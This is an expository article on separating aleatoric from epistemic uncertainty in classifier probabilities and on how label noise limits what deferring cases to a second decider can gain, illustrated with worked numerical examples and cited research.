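# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in classifier probabilities, and the limit label noise sets on deferral

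## What a classifier's probability says and what it leaves out

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "melanoma" or "benign" for a photograph of a mole. Most classifiers also give each label a probability, and the people who run them use those probabilities to pick out cases that need a closer look. A probability near one half can reflect aleatoric uncertainty, where the outcome is close to random given everything in the input, or epistemic uncertainty, where the model lacks knowledge that more data or a better model would supply.

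Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the two kinds of uncertainty with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases. Looking the word up removes the epistemic uncertainty about its meaning, but the uncertainty about a fair toss is aleatoric and remains however much one studies. The source of the uncertainty matters when a system can refuse, wait or pass the case on. A system that has to answer at once should name the more likely label either way.

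### The reported probability and the true one

A neural-network classifier computes one score per label for an input x. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which yields positive probabilities that add up to one. The model's answer is the label with the largest probability, and that probability is its *confidence*. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses this measure. A user can also ask a language model for a label and a percentage together, and researchers call that percentage *verbalized confidence*.

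A classifier's probabilities estimate the *true label probability*, η(x), which is the chance of each label given the input x, under the process that produces the labels. When the only labels are 0 and 1, η(x) stands for the chance of label 1. A data set usually holds one recorded label per input. That label is a single draw from η(x), so η(x) itself is not observed. *Label noise* is variation in the recorded label for a fixed input, whether from chance, legitimate disagreement or recording mistakes.

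Aleatoric uncertainty is the doubt about the label that would remain if we knew η(x) exactly, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing η(x). The boundary between them shifts when the input changes, for example when a clinic adds a blood test to a scan, and researchers dispute where to draw it.

Even someone who knew η(x) would make mistakes. The best policy is to name the most likely label. Its probability, η_max(x), is the *best achievable accuracy* at x for anyone who sees only x. The average of 1 − η_max(x) over all inputs is the *Bayes error*, the lowest error rate possible from the given inputs. For two labels, it is the average of min{η(x), 1 − η(x)} (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*).

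For an actual model h, the *chance of being right*, η_h(x), is the true probability of the label h predicts for x. When h predicts the most likely label, η_h(x) equals η_max(x), even if the model's reported probability is far off. Otherwise, η_h(x) is lower. The average of η_max(x) − η_h(x) is the model's *avoidable error*.

### Calibration

The usual standard for reported probabilities is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A model is calibrated if 60% of the cases for which it reports 0.60 for label 1 have that label, and the same match holds at every other reported value. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | h(X) = p) = p for every p, where h(X) is here the reported probability.

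The common way to check this is to sort the cases into bins by reported probability and compare the average reported probability in each bin with the observed frequency. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases. Hoarau (2026) shows in *Can we trust our models?* that this estimate approaches the true calibration error as the bins become finer and the data grow, provided the observed frequency varies smoothly with the reported probability.

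How well current models meet the standard depends heavily on the task. On text annotation, *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports median calibration errors of 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Sonnet 5, all from verbalized confidence. The error was much larger in a test on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The model put its chance of resolving them at 0.617 on average, but the observed rate was 0.103. Its probabilities still ranked the conjectures better than random ordering would, since in about 71% of pairs of one resolved and one unresolved conjecture, the resolved one had the higher stated probability.

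Accuracy is no guide either. Across 15 models and 200 questions, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

Engineers can often repair miscalibration by using held-out data to adjust the reported probabilities. But even a perfectly calibrated classifier can report the wrong probability for individual inputs, because calibration only constrains averages. In an extreme case given by Ushio and colleagues, a model ignores its input and always reports the overall share of label 1. The model is calibrated, though its report may be far from η(x) almost everywhere. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, describe a calibrated cancer-risk model that assigns 0.6 to a group of patients. Sixty percent of the group have cancer, but the rate could be 100% in one half of the group and 20% in the other.

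### A fair coin and a trick coin

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the gap with two coins. One is known to be fair. The other always lands the same way, but we don't know which way, and heads and tails are equally likely. The correct probability of heads on the next flip is 50% for both coins.

The fair coin and the trick coin differ in the probabilities they give for two flips. With the fair coin, each of the four possible sequences has probability 0.25. The trick coin always lands the same way, so two heads and two tails each have probability 0.5, and a mixed result cannot occur. Seeing one flip of the trick coin therefore moves the probability of heads on the next flip from 0.5 to either 1 or 0, while seeing one flip of the fair coin leaves it at 0.5. The uncertainty about the trick coin is epistemic, and one observation removes all of it.

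The difference matters when making decisions. Suppose a player wants as many heads as possible in ten flips and may choose a coin before each flip. Using only the fair coin yields five heads on average. A player who starts with the trick coin, stays with it after heads and switches to the fair coin after tails can expect 7.25 heads. Half the time this plan yields ten heads, and the other half it yields an average of 4.5 from the nine remaining fair flips. A player could not arrive at this plan from single-flip probabilities alone, because they are the same for both coins.

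The point also holds when the odds are uneven. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) contrasts two beliefs about a coin. In the first, the coin lands heads two times in three. In the second, the coin has a 2/3 probability of being two-headed and is otherwise two-tailed. Both beliefs give tails a probability of 1/3 on one toss, but the probability of three tails in a row is 1/27 under the first and 1/3 under the second.

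Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) apply this distinction to prediction models in *Experts Don't Cheat*. A calibrated model may output 50% for a coin because the coin is fair, or because the model gives the same output for coins with opposite biases and the biases cancel. The model is already optimal for the fair coin, but a better model would give each of the biased coins a different probability.

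### Abstention, deferral and cascades

System designers can arrange a second look at a case in several ways, which takes time or money, or they can do without an answer. *Abstention* means declining to answer a case, which then drops out of the accuracy count. In its standard form, the model answers if its confidence reaches a threshold τ and otherwise gives no answer. *GLiDE* (2026) describes such a policy with two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the model answers itself, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. Raising τ is meant to lower the risk, but it usually lowers coverage too. Developers can also train a model to choose "I don't know" as one of its options. *GLiDE* uses "abstention" only for this learned behaviour and calls the threshold policy "deferral".

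From here on, *deferral* means passing a case to someone else who must answer it. A *deferral rule* selects, before the outcome is known, which cases go to a *second decider* m, a person or a larger model with its own chance of being right, η_m(x). Every case now counts towards the score, including those the model passes on. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, show that this changes which cases the model should pass on. For example, if a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment and the doctor is even worse, a model that abstains when in doubt would abstain on these cases, but the combined system does better if the model answers them. Madras and colleagues also prove that training a model to defer is equivalent to training it to abstain when the second decider's expected loss is the same on every case, so the difference between the two comes from the second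 decider being better at some cases than others.

A *cascade* applies deferral to a sequence of models. As Jitkrittum and colleagues describe it, the model that needs the least compute runs first, and a deferral rule determines whether to accept its answer. If not, the next model runs, using more compute. The aim is accuracy close to that of the largest model with less compute on average. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, explains the closely related method of routing, in which a router selects a single model for each query, whereas a cascade may run several in turn.

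### Three groups of cases

In an invented example, a system receives 1,000 cases with two possible labels, and the cases fall into three groups that the operator cannot see.

| Group | Cases | True probability of label 1 | Best achievable accuracy | Model right | Second decider right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.98 or 0.02 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| B | 200 | 0.60 in every case | 60% | 60% | 60% |
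| C | 200 | 0.95 in 61.1% of cases, 0.05 in the rest | 95% | 60% | 90% |

Group A holds the easy cases, in which both deciders always name the most likely label and are wrong only in the 2% of cases where chance produces a different one. In group B, the best anyone can do is always name label 1 and be right 60% of the time, and both deciders do that.

Group C mixes about 122 cases that almost certainly carry label 1 with about 78 that almost certainly carry label 0. The model does not separate them and reports 0.60 for all 200, so it predicts label 1 every time. That prediction is right for 95% of the larger part and 5% of the smaller part, or 60% overall. The second decider separates most of the cases. To be right 90% of the time, it has to choose the more likely label in about 94% of the 200 cases.

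The Bayes error of the whole set is 10.2%, which means an expected 12 unavoidable mistakes in group A, 80 in B and 10 in C. The model makes 172 mistakes on average. The 70 avoidable ones are all in group C, so deferring cases from B cannot reduce the expected number of mistakes.

An operator who sees only the model's probabilities cannot act on this. The model assigns label 1 a probability of 0.60 in both B and C. In B, 60% of the cases, about 120 of 200, carry label 1. In C, the frequency of label 1 is 0.611 × 0.95 + 0.389 × 0.05, which is also 0.60. The model is therefore calibrated in each group and in the two combined, and a larger test set of the same kind would only confirm this. Both groups go to the second decider if the confidence threshold is above 0.60 and below the model's confidence in A, and neither does if the threshold is 0.60 or less.

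Recalibration cannot help, because a method that maps each reported number to a corrected number must map 0.60 to the same value in both groups. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) states more generally that calibration after training gives a decision-maker no information about how far a particular prediction may lie from the true probability. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, using X-rays as an example. A model reports a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast, either because every such scan is ambiguous or because the scans are an even mix of clear cases that the model does not distinguish. If each scan has one label and no scan appears twice, the labels split evenly in both situations.

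### Splitting the variance

The hidden difference between B and C has an exact size. A label that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), so a report of 0.60 implies a variance of 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. This is a measure of *total uncertainty*, the spread of the final predicted distribution. The law of total variance splits it over any set of cases that share the same report:

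Var(Y) = E[η(x)(1 − η(x))] + Var(η(x))

The aleatoric term, E[η(x)(1 − η(x))], is the average variance that remains when η(x) is known. The epistemic term, Var(η(x)), measures how much the true probabilities differ among cases that the model treats alike. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, prove the corresponding split for any calibrated model with numerical outcomes.

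In group B, every case has η(x) = 0.60, so the aleatoric term is 0.24 and the epistemic term is zero. In group C, η(x) is either 0.95 or 0.05, so the aleatoric term is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 in every case. These two values are 0.90 apart and have weights 0.611 and 0.389, so the epistemic term, which is their variance, is 0.90² × 0.611 × 0.389 = 0.1925. The two terms again add to 0.24, but about four fifths of the total is epistemic.

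The epistemic term in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) can be read directly as the expected drop in squared error from learning the true probability. Learning η(x) for each case in C would cut the expected squared error from 0.24 to 0.0475, while in B it would leave the error unchanged.

Many papers use entropy instead of variance, and the split works the same way. For group C, the total uncertainty is 0.971 bits, of which 0.286 are aleatoric and 0.685 epistemic.

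Neither measure translates directly into correct answers. Perez-Lebel and colleagues consider cases that all receive a score of 0.7, although the true probability is 0.6 in one region and 0.8 in another. If the regions are equally large, the epistemic variance is 0.01. Label 1 is still the better answer in both regions, so a second decider who knew the true probabilities would report more accurate probabilities but choose the same labels. Resolving epistemic uncertainty can improve accuracy only in cases where the model chooses the wrong label.

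### A distribution over probabilities

A single reported probability cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because it is already an average over the probabilities considered plausible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show this with a coin of unknown bias. Someone who considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally plausible and someone who is certain that the coin is fair both give heads a probability of 1/2, even though only the first is uncertain about the bias.

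A model can fix this by reporting a distribution over possible values of η(x) instead of only their average. For a case in group B, the right distribution puts all its weight on 0.60. For a case in group C, given only what the model can distinguish, it puts weight 0.611 on 0.95 and 0.389 on 0.05. Both distributions have mean 0.60, and the spread around that mean is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Researchers call this a second-order distribution, and Ahdritz and colleagues call a model that outputs one a higher-order predictor. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) notes that some methods produce a set of candidate probabilities instead.

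A second-order distribution can be wrong in ways that ordinary calibration does not detect. A model could assign group C's two-point distribution to the cases in group B, and the mean would still match the observed 60%. Johnson and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition, second-order calibration, which requires the reported variance to equal the actual variance of the true probabilities among inputs the model does not distinguish. By that standard, the correct variance is zero in B and 0.1925 in C.

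## Deciding which uncertainty counts as irreducible

How much of a classifier's uncertainty is irreducible depends on the inputs, the model class (the set of functions that training can choose from) and the data that someone could still collect. In group B of the invented example, label 1 has probability 0.60 in all 200 cases. Suppose the input is a photograph of a mole, and a blood test would divide these cases into two halves, in which label 1 has probabilities 0.95 and 0.25. The average is still 0.60, so anyone who sees only the photograph can be right at most 60% of the time. Someone who also has the blood test can reach 85% by choosing the more likely label in each half, which is right 95% of the time in one and 75% in the other. About half of the variance that was aleatoric given the photograph alone (0.1225 of 0.24) is now a difference between the halves that a model with the blood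 test result could learn.

Adding a feature can also raise epistemic uncertainty. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates this with two classes that overlap when plotted on a single feature. A second feature separates them, which lowers the aleatoric uncertainty, but epistemic uncertainty rises because more of the larger space contains no training data.

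Even aleatoric uncertainty falls only on average as information is added, and it can rise in a particular case. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, gives the example of a 1,000-square-foot apartment listed at $10 million. Given only those facts, the apartment is almost certain not to sell. If the listing adds that it is a Park Avenue penthouse, the chance of a sale may move close to one half, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

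### From games of chance to machine learning

The ideas of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are nearly as old as probability theory. Fox and Ulkumen (2011), citing Ian Hacking's 1975 history *The Emergence of Probability*, find both in the work of Blaise Pascal. He and Pierre de Fermat asked how players should divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance, whose outcome could differ each time they played it. Soon afterwards, Pascal treated belief in God as a wager. God either exists or does not, so the uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about a fixed fact.

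Risk engineers later put the distinction to practical use. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) cites special issues of the journal *Reliability Engineering and System Safety* from 1996 and 2004. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) credits Hora (1996) and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) with the proposal that total uncertainty splits into an aleatoric and an epistemic part.

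The terms became popular in machine learning through work by Yarin Gal and others in 2016 and 2017, including Kendall and Gal's paper on computer vision. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, quotes that paper's definition of epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the same criterion of reducibility in their survey, although they also ask what "reducible" means.

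### The determinist's objection

A coin toss is the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. *Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue*, a half-joking online post, extends the objection to dice, thermal noise in sensors and turbulent air. All of these obey deterministic classical mechanics, so an imaginary being that knew the exact state of every particle (Laplace's demon) could predict them. On this view, the textbook cases of aleatoric uncertainty are all epistemic.

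The usual reply is that the split depends on the analysis and its purpose. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes it as the analyst's decision about where to stop refining. The uncertainty in a coin toss is aleatoric for a football captain who has to call it, and epistemic for an engineer building a machine that always throws heads. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof et al., ICLR Blogposts, 2025) reports that Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen similarly concluded that the choice of word is subjective and serves to tell others which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce.

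That reply leaves less room for arbitrary choice than it seems to. Once the inputs and the labelling process are fixed, η(x) has a definite value even in a deterministic universe. It is the share of label 1 among all the physical situations that produce the same x. A richer input would help tell those situations apart, as the determinist has shown, but a decider who sees only x doesn't have one.

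Some randomness may remain whatever inputs a model uses. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) separates practical irreducibility, which is relative to a chosen model, from fundamental irreducibility, which is part of the underlying theory. Standard quantum mechanics, for instance, gives only a probability for when a radioactive atom will decay. Both kinds of uncertainty behave the same way in calculations, but adding a measurement can reduce only the practical kind.

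Treating the input as fixed is harder when the system can ask for more information. Kirchhof and colleagues consider a chatbot that can ask its user follow-up questions. The uncertainty that remains given the conversation so far is irreducible, and therefore aleatoric, but it is also epistemic because the next question might resolve it. Following an earlier argument by Faber, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen treated the uncertainty in a similar engineering problem as epistemic until the agent decides to stop asking, and as aleatoric from then on. A classifier that must either answer or defer reaches that point when it chooses between the two.

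### Definitions that contradict each other

Kirchhof and colleagues list nine schools of thought, some of which contradict each other. One of their examples has the same structure as the trick coin, which always lands heads or always lands tails. When a learner has ruled out every probability of heads except 0 and 1, one school says its epistemic uncertainty is as high as it can be, and another says it is close to zero.

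Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement among the plausible models, since the two remaining models contradict each other completely, but it is close to zero if it means the number of models that still fit, because only two are left. Under a third definition, it is how far an input lies from the training data, which the two remaining probabilities alone do not determine.

The entropy split follows the first school. It assigns one bit of epistemic uncertainty to the trick coin but only 0.28 bits to a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally plausible, although most people would say they know less about the second coin. This ordering is the useful one for deferral, because learning which way the trick coin falls raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, while learning the exact bias of the other coin raises it to 75% on average.

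*JUCAL* recommends treating both states as very high epistemic uncertainty without worrying about which is higher. It also warns against reading too much into the extreme case, where a group of models splits between probabilities near 0 and near 1. Common neural networks tend to produce such probabilities far from the training data, so the input is probably unfamiliar, and the split is poor evidence that the label involves no chance.

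A similar conflict over aleatoric uncertainty matters more for deferral. Suppose x takes the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and label 1 has probability 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. A logistic regression that is linear in x cannot fit this pattern, because its predicted probability can only rise, fall or stay constant as x increases. With unlimited data, it outputs the overall average, 0.37, for every x. It therefore always predicts label 0 and is right 63% of the time, while the best achievable accuracy is 90%.

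One school defines aleatoric uncertainty as the risk that remains for the best model in the chosen class. More data will not improve this logistic regression, so its whole error rate of 37% is aleatoric under that definition. Another school counts only the variation in the label at each input, which gives 10% and excludes the other 27 points. Kirchhof and colleagues cite Hüllermeier and Waegeman in support of the second view, on the grounds that choosing a stronger model class can also reduce uncertainty.

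*JUCAL* argues that the conflict disappears when the model class is expressive enough, because a sufficiently large neural network can approximate practically any function. Such a class does contain a good approximation, but training on limited data may not find it, and the first model in a cascade is kept small to save compute. Anyone planning to defer should therefore count the 27 points as epistemic, because a larger model that sees the same x could recover them. An operator who classed them as aleatoric would never defer those cases. Defining aleatoric uncertainty through η(x) makes the 27 points epistemic, since η(x) does not depend on the model.

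### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues think the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover everything researchers have used them for. In their 2024 paper, they show that "aleatoric" has referred to several different quantities, including the randomness of the training data and the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited training. These quantities can differ greatly. For example, when estimating the bias of a fair coin from repeated tosses, the total entropy of the data grows without limit as the tosses accumulate, but the uncertainty about the bias shrinks towards zero.

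The fuller version, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, begins with a decision. Someone must choose an action a without knowing a quantity z, and a loss function ℓ(a, z) states how bad each action would be for each value of z. The model supplies beliefs p(z). The best action under those beliefs is the one with the lowest expected loss, and that lowest expected loss is the uncertainty:

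h[p] = min over a of E[ℓ(a, z)], with z drawn from p

The choice of loss determines the uncertainty measure h, and familiar measures such as variance and entropy arise this way. The reducible part is the amount by which h is expected to fall after new data arrive. Calculating it requires specifying which data will be collected, how much, and how the model will learn from them.

For a classifier that has to name a label, the natural loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so h is one minus the confidence. A reported confidence of 0.60 gives h = 0.40 in both group B and group C. Learning η(x) exactly would leave h at 0.40 in B and lower it to 0.05 in C. Over the 200 cases in C, that reduction of 0.35 equals 70 mistakes, which are the avoidable ones.

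How much uncertainty is reducible depends on the loss. In the earlier example, the classifier reports 0.7 for inputs whose true probabilities are 0.6 or 0.8. Learning the true probabilities lowers the expected squared error but not the expected number of wrong labels, so an operator who cares only about correct labels has no reason to learn them.

Because h comes entirely from the model's own beliefs, an overconfident model has low uncertainty by this measure however often it is wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept this limitation and treat evaluation against the real world as a separate matter. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) starts from the same idea but evaluates the expected loss at the true distribution, so its decomposition includes a bias term for the model's distance from that distribution.

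### When more of the same data never helps

The phrase "given enough data" doesn't specify where the data come from. Young uses this ambiguity in a small example. The input X is either 0 or 1, and a single fair coin flip sets a hidden bit J, which then stays fixed. At X = 0 the labels are fair coin flips independent of J, while at X = 1 the label always equals J. All the training data lie at X = 0, and the model has to predict a label at X = 1.

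In effect, the model is trained on a fair coin and then tested on a trick coin. Even a million training cases leave the probability at one half, because they would look the same whichever value J had. One label observed at X = 1 is enough to determine J.

The total uncertainty at X = 1 is one bit. Someone who knew J would have no uncertainty, so the aleatoric part is zero. The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between J and the label, which is how much learning J lowers the label's entropy. This equals one bit however large the training set grows, so the measure classes all of the uncertainty as epistemic. But epistemic uncertainty is defined as uncertainty that vanishes with more training data, and this uncertainty never does. It cannot be aleatoric either, because that part is zero. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the measure and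 the definition.

The result still holds if the label at X = 1 is partly random. If that label differs from J 10% of the time, about 0.47 bits of its uncertainty are aleatoric and 0.53 are epistemic. Data at X = 0 still don't reduce the epistemic part, but ten labels from X = 1 reduce it to below 0.01 bits.

A similar problem can arise when X = 1 is rare in the training set, not only when it is absent. Suppose one training case in 10,000 comes from X = 1, with the same 10% noise. More data will eventually resolve the epistemic uncertainty, but Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of it remains after 7,800 cases. This can happen with a rare type of patient or document even in a large data set.

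New data can also move uncertainty from one category to the other. Let J and the label Y be independent fair bits. Knowing J does not help predict Y, so the uncertainty about Y is all aleatoric. Suppose a sensor then reports whether J and Y differ. Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but learning J would now reveal it, so the uncertainty about Y has become entirely epistemic.

Young proposes three categories of uncertainty instead of two. *Aleatoric* uncertainty remains even when the hidden state is known. *Sample-reducible* epistemic uncertainty disappears with more data from the same source. *Mechanism-reducible* epistemic uncertainty disappears only with data from a different source.

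One might answer that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some data or other. Young's response is that this gives up the definition as written and makes reducibility depend on which data one may collect. It also fails to match practice, where engineers test an estimate of epistemic uncertainty by checking that it shrinks as the training set grows. (Young also proves that disagreement among models can miss mechanism-reducible uncertainty entirely.)

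The third category is promising for deferral. A lender that records repayment only for the applicants it approves learns little about those it always rejects, and retraining on more approved loans may not change that. A loan officer who used to work at a bank that lent to such people may know the answer from the same application form. A larger model trained on the first lender's records would lack that experience just as the small one does, so the analysis has to consider where the second decider's experience comes from.

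### What the two-way distinction is still good for

Few of these critics want to abolish the terms. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep them as umbrella terms, provided that authors define what they mean. *JUCAL* defends the distinction more firmly. It suggests defining each kind of uncertainty by the actions that reduce it, because the effects of those actions are measurable, whereas other definitions rest on mental constructs. The paper expects the following effects on average.

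| Change | Epistemic uncertainty | Aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| More training cases | Falls | No effect |
| Better prior assumptions | Falls | No effect |
| More features per case | Usually rises | Falls if the features are informative |
| Less noise | Falls | Falls strongly |

In the paper's experiments, estimated epistemic uncertainty fell significantly with more training data on all six data sets under one method of selecting models, and on five under another. Estimated aleatoric uncertainty rose on some data sets and fell on others, with a slight average increase. These results fit the first row, although the paper calls the estimates noisy and the experiments too limited.

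The scheme still requires an agreed definition of "training case". The uncertainty that more frequent measurements remove is aleatoric if a hospital treats each patient's whole history as one case, because the measurements are then extra features, but epistemic if it treats each measurement as a case. Young's example also shows that the first row applies only if the new cases come from a source that carries information about the query.

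Once those choices are written down, the aleatoric and epistemic categories are enough to determine whether anyone could do better on a given input, but not how. An operator deciding between more data, a different source of data and a larger model needs to know which would remove the epistemic uncertainty.

### Three sources of label noise

Aleatoric uncertainty also needs dividing, because recorded labels vary for different reasons. One reason is chance in the outcome itself. For example, two patients may have identical photographs of a mole, but only one of the moles turns malignant within five years. Both records are correct, so asking more doctors to check them doesn't reduce the uncertainty. Only a further input, such as a blood test or a later photograph, makes the outcome more predictable.

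Legitimate disagreement is different, because there may be no fact that the annotators are missing. Suppose 60% of competent readers find a comment offensive and the data set records the view of one reader chosen at random. The best achievable accuracy on that comment is 60%. Clearer guidelines may narrow the disagreement, and telling the model who the reader is makes part of it predictable. The operator can also change the question by recording the majority view of a panel. With five independent readers, the majority says "offensive" 68% of the time, and with 101 readers about 98%. The readers disagree as much as before, but the label no longer reflects it. That may suit a moderation team that needs a single policy, but it is a poor choice if the team wants to know how the minority reacts.

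Of the three, only recording mistakes can be fixed by better bookkeeping, such as double entry, audits or comparison with the original documents. Fewer mistakes also reduce epistemic uncertainty, since each training case then carries more information. Suppose the true label is 1 with probability 0.95 and clerks swap 10% of labels at random. The recorded label is then 1 with probability 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. No decider can score above 86% against these records, even one who labels 95% of the patients correctly.

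Random swaps at that rate leave the most likely label unchanged, but one-sided mistakes may change it. If the true probability of label 1 is 0.70 and clerks miss 40% of the positive cases, the recorded probability is only 0.42. A model that learns the records perfectly will predict 0 and be 58% accurate against them, the highest accuracy they allow, while being wrong about 70% of the patients.

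## How much deferral can gain when labels are noisy

Label noise limits the accuracy of the second decider as well as the model, so it limits how many mistakes deferral can remove. If the second decider has no information about the case beyond the input, deferral can raise accuracy by at most the model's avoidable error.

### Deriving the limit

Let r(x) equal 1 for inputs that go to the second decider and 0 for inputs that the model answers. The system is right with probability η_h(x) when the model answers and η_m(x) when the second decider does, so its accuracy is

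E[(1 − r(x)) η_h(x) + r(x) η_m(x)] = E[η_h(x)] + E[r(x)(η_m(x) − η_h(x))]

On the right-hand side, E[η_h(x)] is the accuracy of the model alone, and the rest is the gain from deferral. Each deferred case adds the other decider's chance of being right minus the model's, which is negative if the model is more likely to be right on that input.

The limit on this gain depends on an assumption:

> Given the input x, the second decider's answer carries no further information about the label.

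The second decider may still know far more than the model in general. The assumption holds for a larger model with more training data, and for a loan officer who reads the same form but learned at another bank how such applicants repay. It fails when the second decider knows something about the individual case that is missing from x, as when a doctor has seen the patient's blood test but the model has only the photograph. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) explicitly allows for an expert with such side information, and the limit need not hold for that expert.

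Under the assumption, the second decider's answer and the label are independent once x is fixed. Write η_y(x) for the true probability of label y and q_y(x) for the probability that the second decider names it. Then

η_m(x) = Σ_y q_y(x) η_y(x) ≤ η_max(x)

because a weighted average of the label probabilities cannot exceed the largest of them. Suppose a reviewer knows that 60% of the cases in group B carry label 1 and tries to match that share by naming label 1 in 60% of them. With nothing to tell the cases apart, the reviewer is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, which is worse than always naming label 1.

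Replacing η_m(x) with its upper bound gives

Gain ≤ E[r(x)(η_max(x) − η_h(x))] ≤ E[η_max(x) − η_h(x)]

The last step holds because η_max(x) − η_h(x) is never negative, so including the cases the model keeps cannot lower the average. The final expression is the avoidable error. Deferral removes all of this error only if the rule defers every case where the model predicts a less likely label and the second decider chooses the most likely label in every deferred case.

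Adding a third decider or taking a vote among several doesn't raise the limit, because any answer that depends only on x is right with probability at most η_max(x). Retraining the model to work alongside the second decider can change which cases the model gets right, but the system's accuracy still cannot exceed one minus the Bayes error.

The same split exists for other ways of scoring predictions. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) write a model's expected loss at x as the loss of the best possible predictor plus the *regret*, the excess that comes from not knowing the true distribution. If a wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, the average regret is the avoidable error.

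### Low confidence without anything to gain

Deferral gains nothing when the model already predicts the most likely label, however low its confidence. Suppose a case has ten possible labels, one with probability 0.19 and the other nine with 0.09 each. A model that predicts the most likely label and correctly reports a confidence of 0.19 will be wrong 81% of the time. Nobody who sees the same input can do better, even though the low confidence makes the case look like an obvious candidate for deferral.

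Deferral can also help when the model is confident. If a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to label 0 when the true probability of label 1 is 0.95, its prediction has a 5% chance of being right. A good second decider would choose label 1 and raise that chance to 95%.

Noise also reduces the gain from deferral when the model predicts a less likely label. With two labels, such a prediction is right with probability 1 − η_max(x), so deferral can add at most 2η_max(x) − 1 to the probability of a right answer, and this limit falls to zero as η_max(x) approaches one half. Correcting 100 such predictions yields 90 more right answers on average if η_max(x) is 0.95, but only 20 if it is 0.60.

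Recording mistakes similarly reduce the measured gain. If clerks record the wrong one of two possible labels in a random share ε of cases, the measured difference in accuracy between any two deciders is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2ε. At a 10% error rate, a true improvement of 30 percentage points is measured as 24. The benefit to patients is unchanged, but the evaluation understates it by a fifth.

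When labeling mistakes are one-sided, deferral can appear to lower accuracy when it actually raises it. In the earlier example of clerks who miss positive cases, a second decider who names label 1 is right for 70% of the patients, while a model that has learned the records is right for 30%. Scored against the records, however, the second decider gets 42% and the model 58%. The limit applies to whichever labels define η(x), so an operator who computes it from faulty records learns how much deferral can improve agreement with those records.

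### The limit in the three-group example

In the example with 1,000 cases, the model alone is 82.8% accurate. Of its 17.2% error, 10.2 points come from label noise and 7.0 are avoidable, so no second decider who sees the same inputs can raise the system's accuracy above 89.8%.

Deferring all of group C to the actual second decider, who is right 90% of the time there, adds 60 correct answers and raises accuracy to 88.8%. This is one percentage point below the limit set by label noise because the second decider chooses the less likely label in about 11 of these cases, each of which lowers the expected number of correct answers by 0.9. Deferring group B does not change accuracy.

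An operator who relies on the second decider's headline accuracy can overestimate the gain from deferral. Suppose the second decider is right on 98% of the easy cases in A, and the operator assumes it is equally accurate everywhere. The operator would then expect deferral to add 76 right answers in B and 76 in C, but it actually adds 0 in B and 60 in C.

### The best rule when deferral has a cost

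Reviews take time or money, so the comparison needs a price. Let c be the cost of one deferral, measured in mistakes. If a mistake costs $20 and a review costs $3, then c is 0.15. Letting the model answer has an expected cost of 1 − η_h(x), while deferring has an expected cost of 1 − η_m(x) + c. Deferral is the cheaper choice when

η_m(x) − η_h(x) > c

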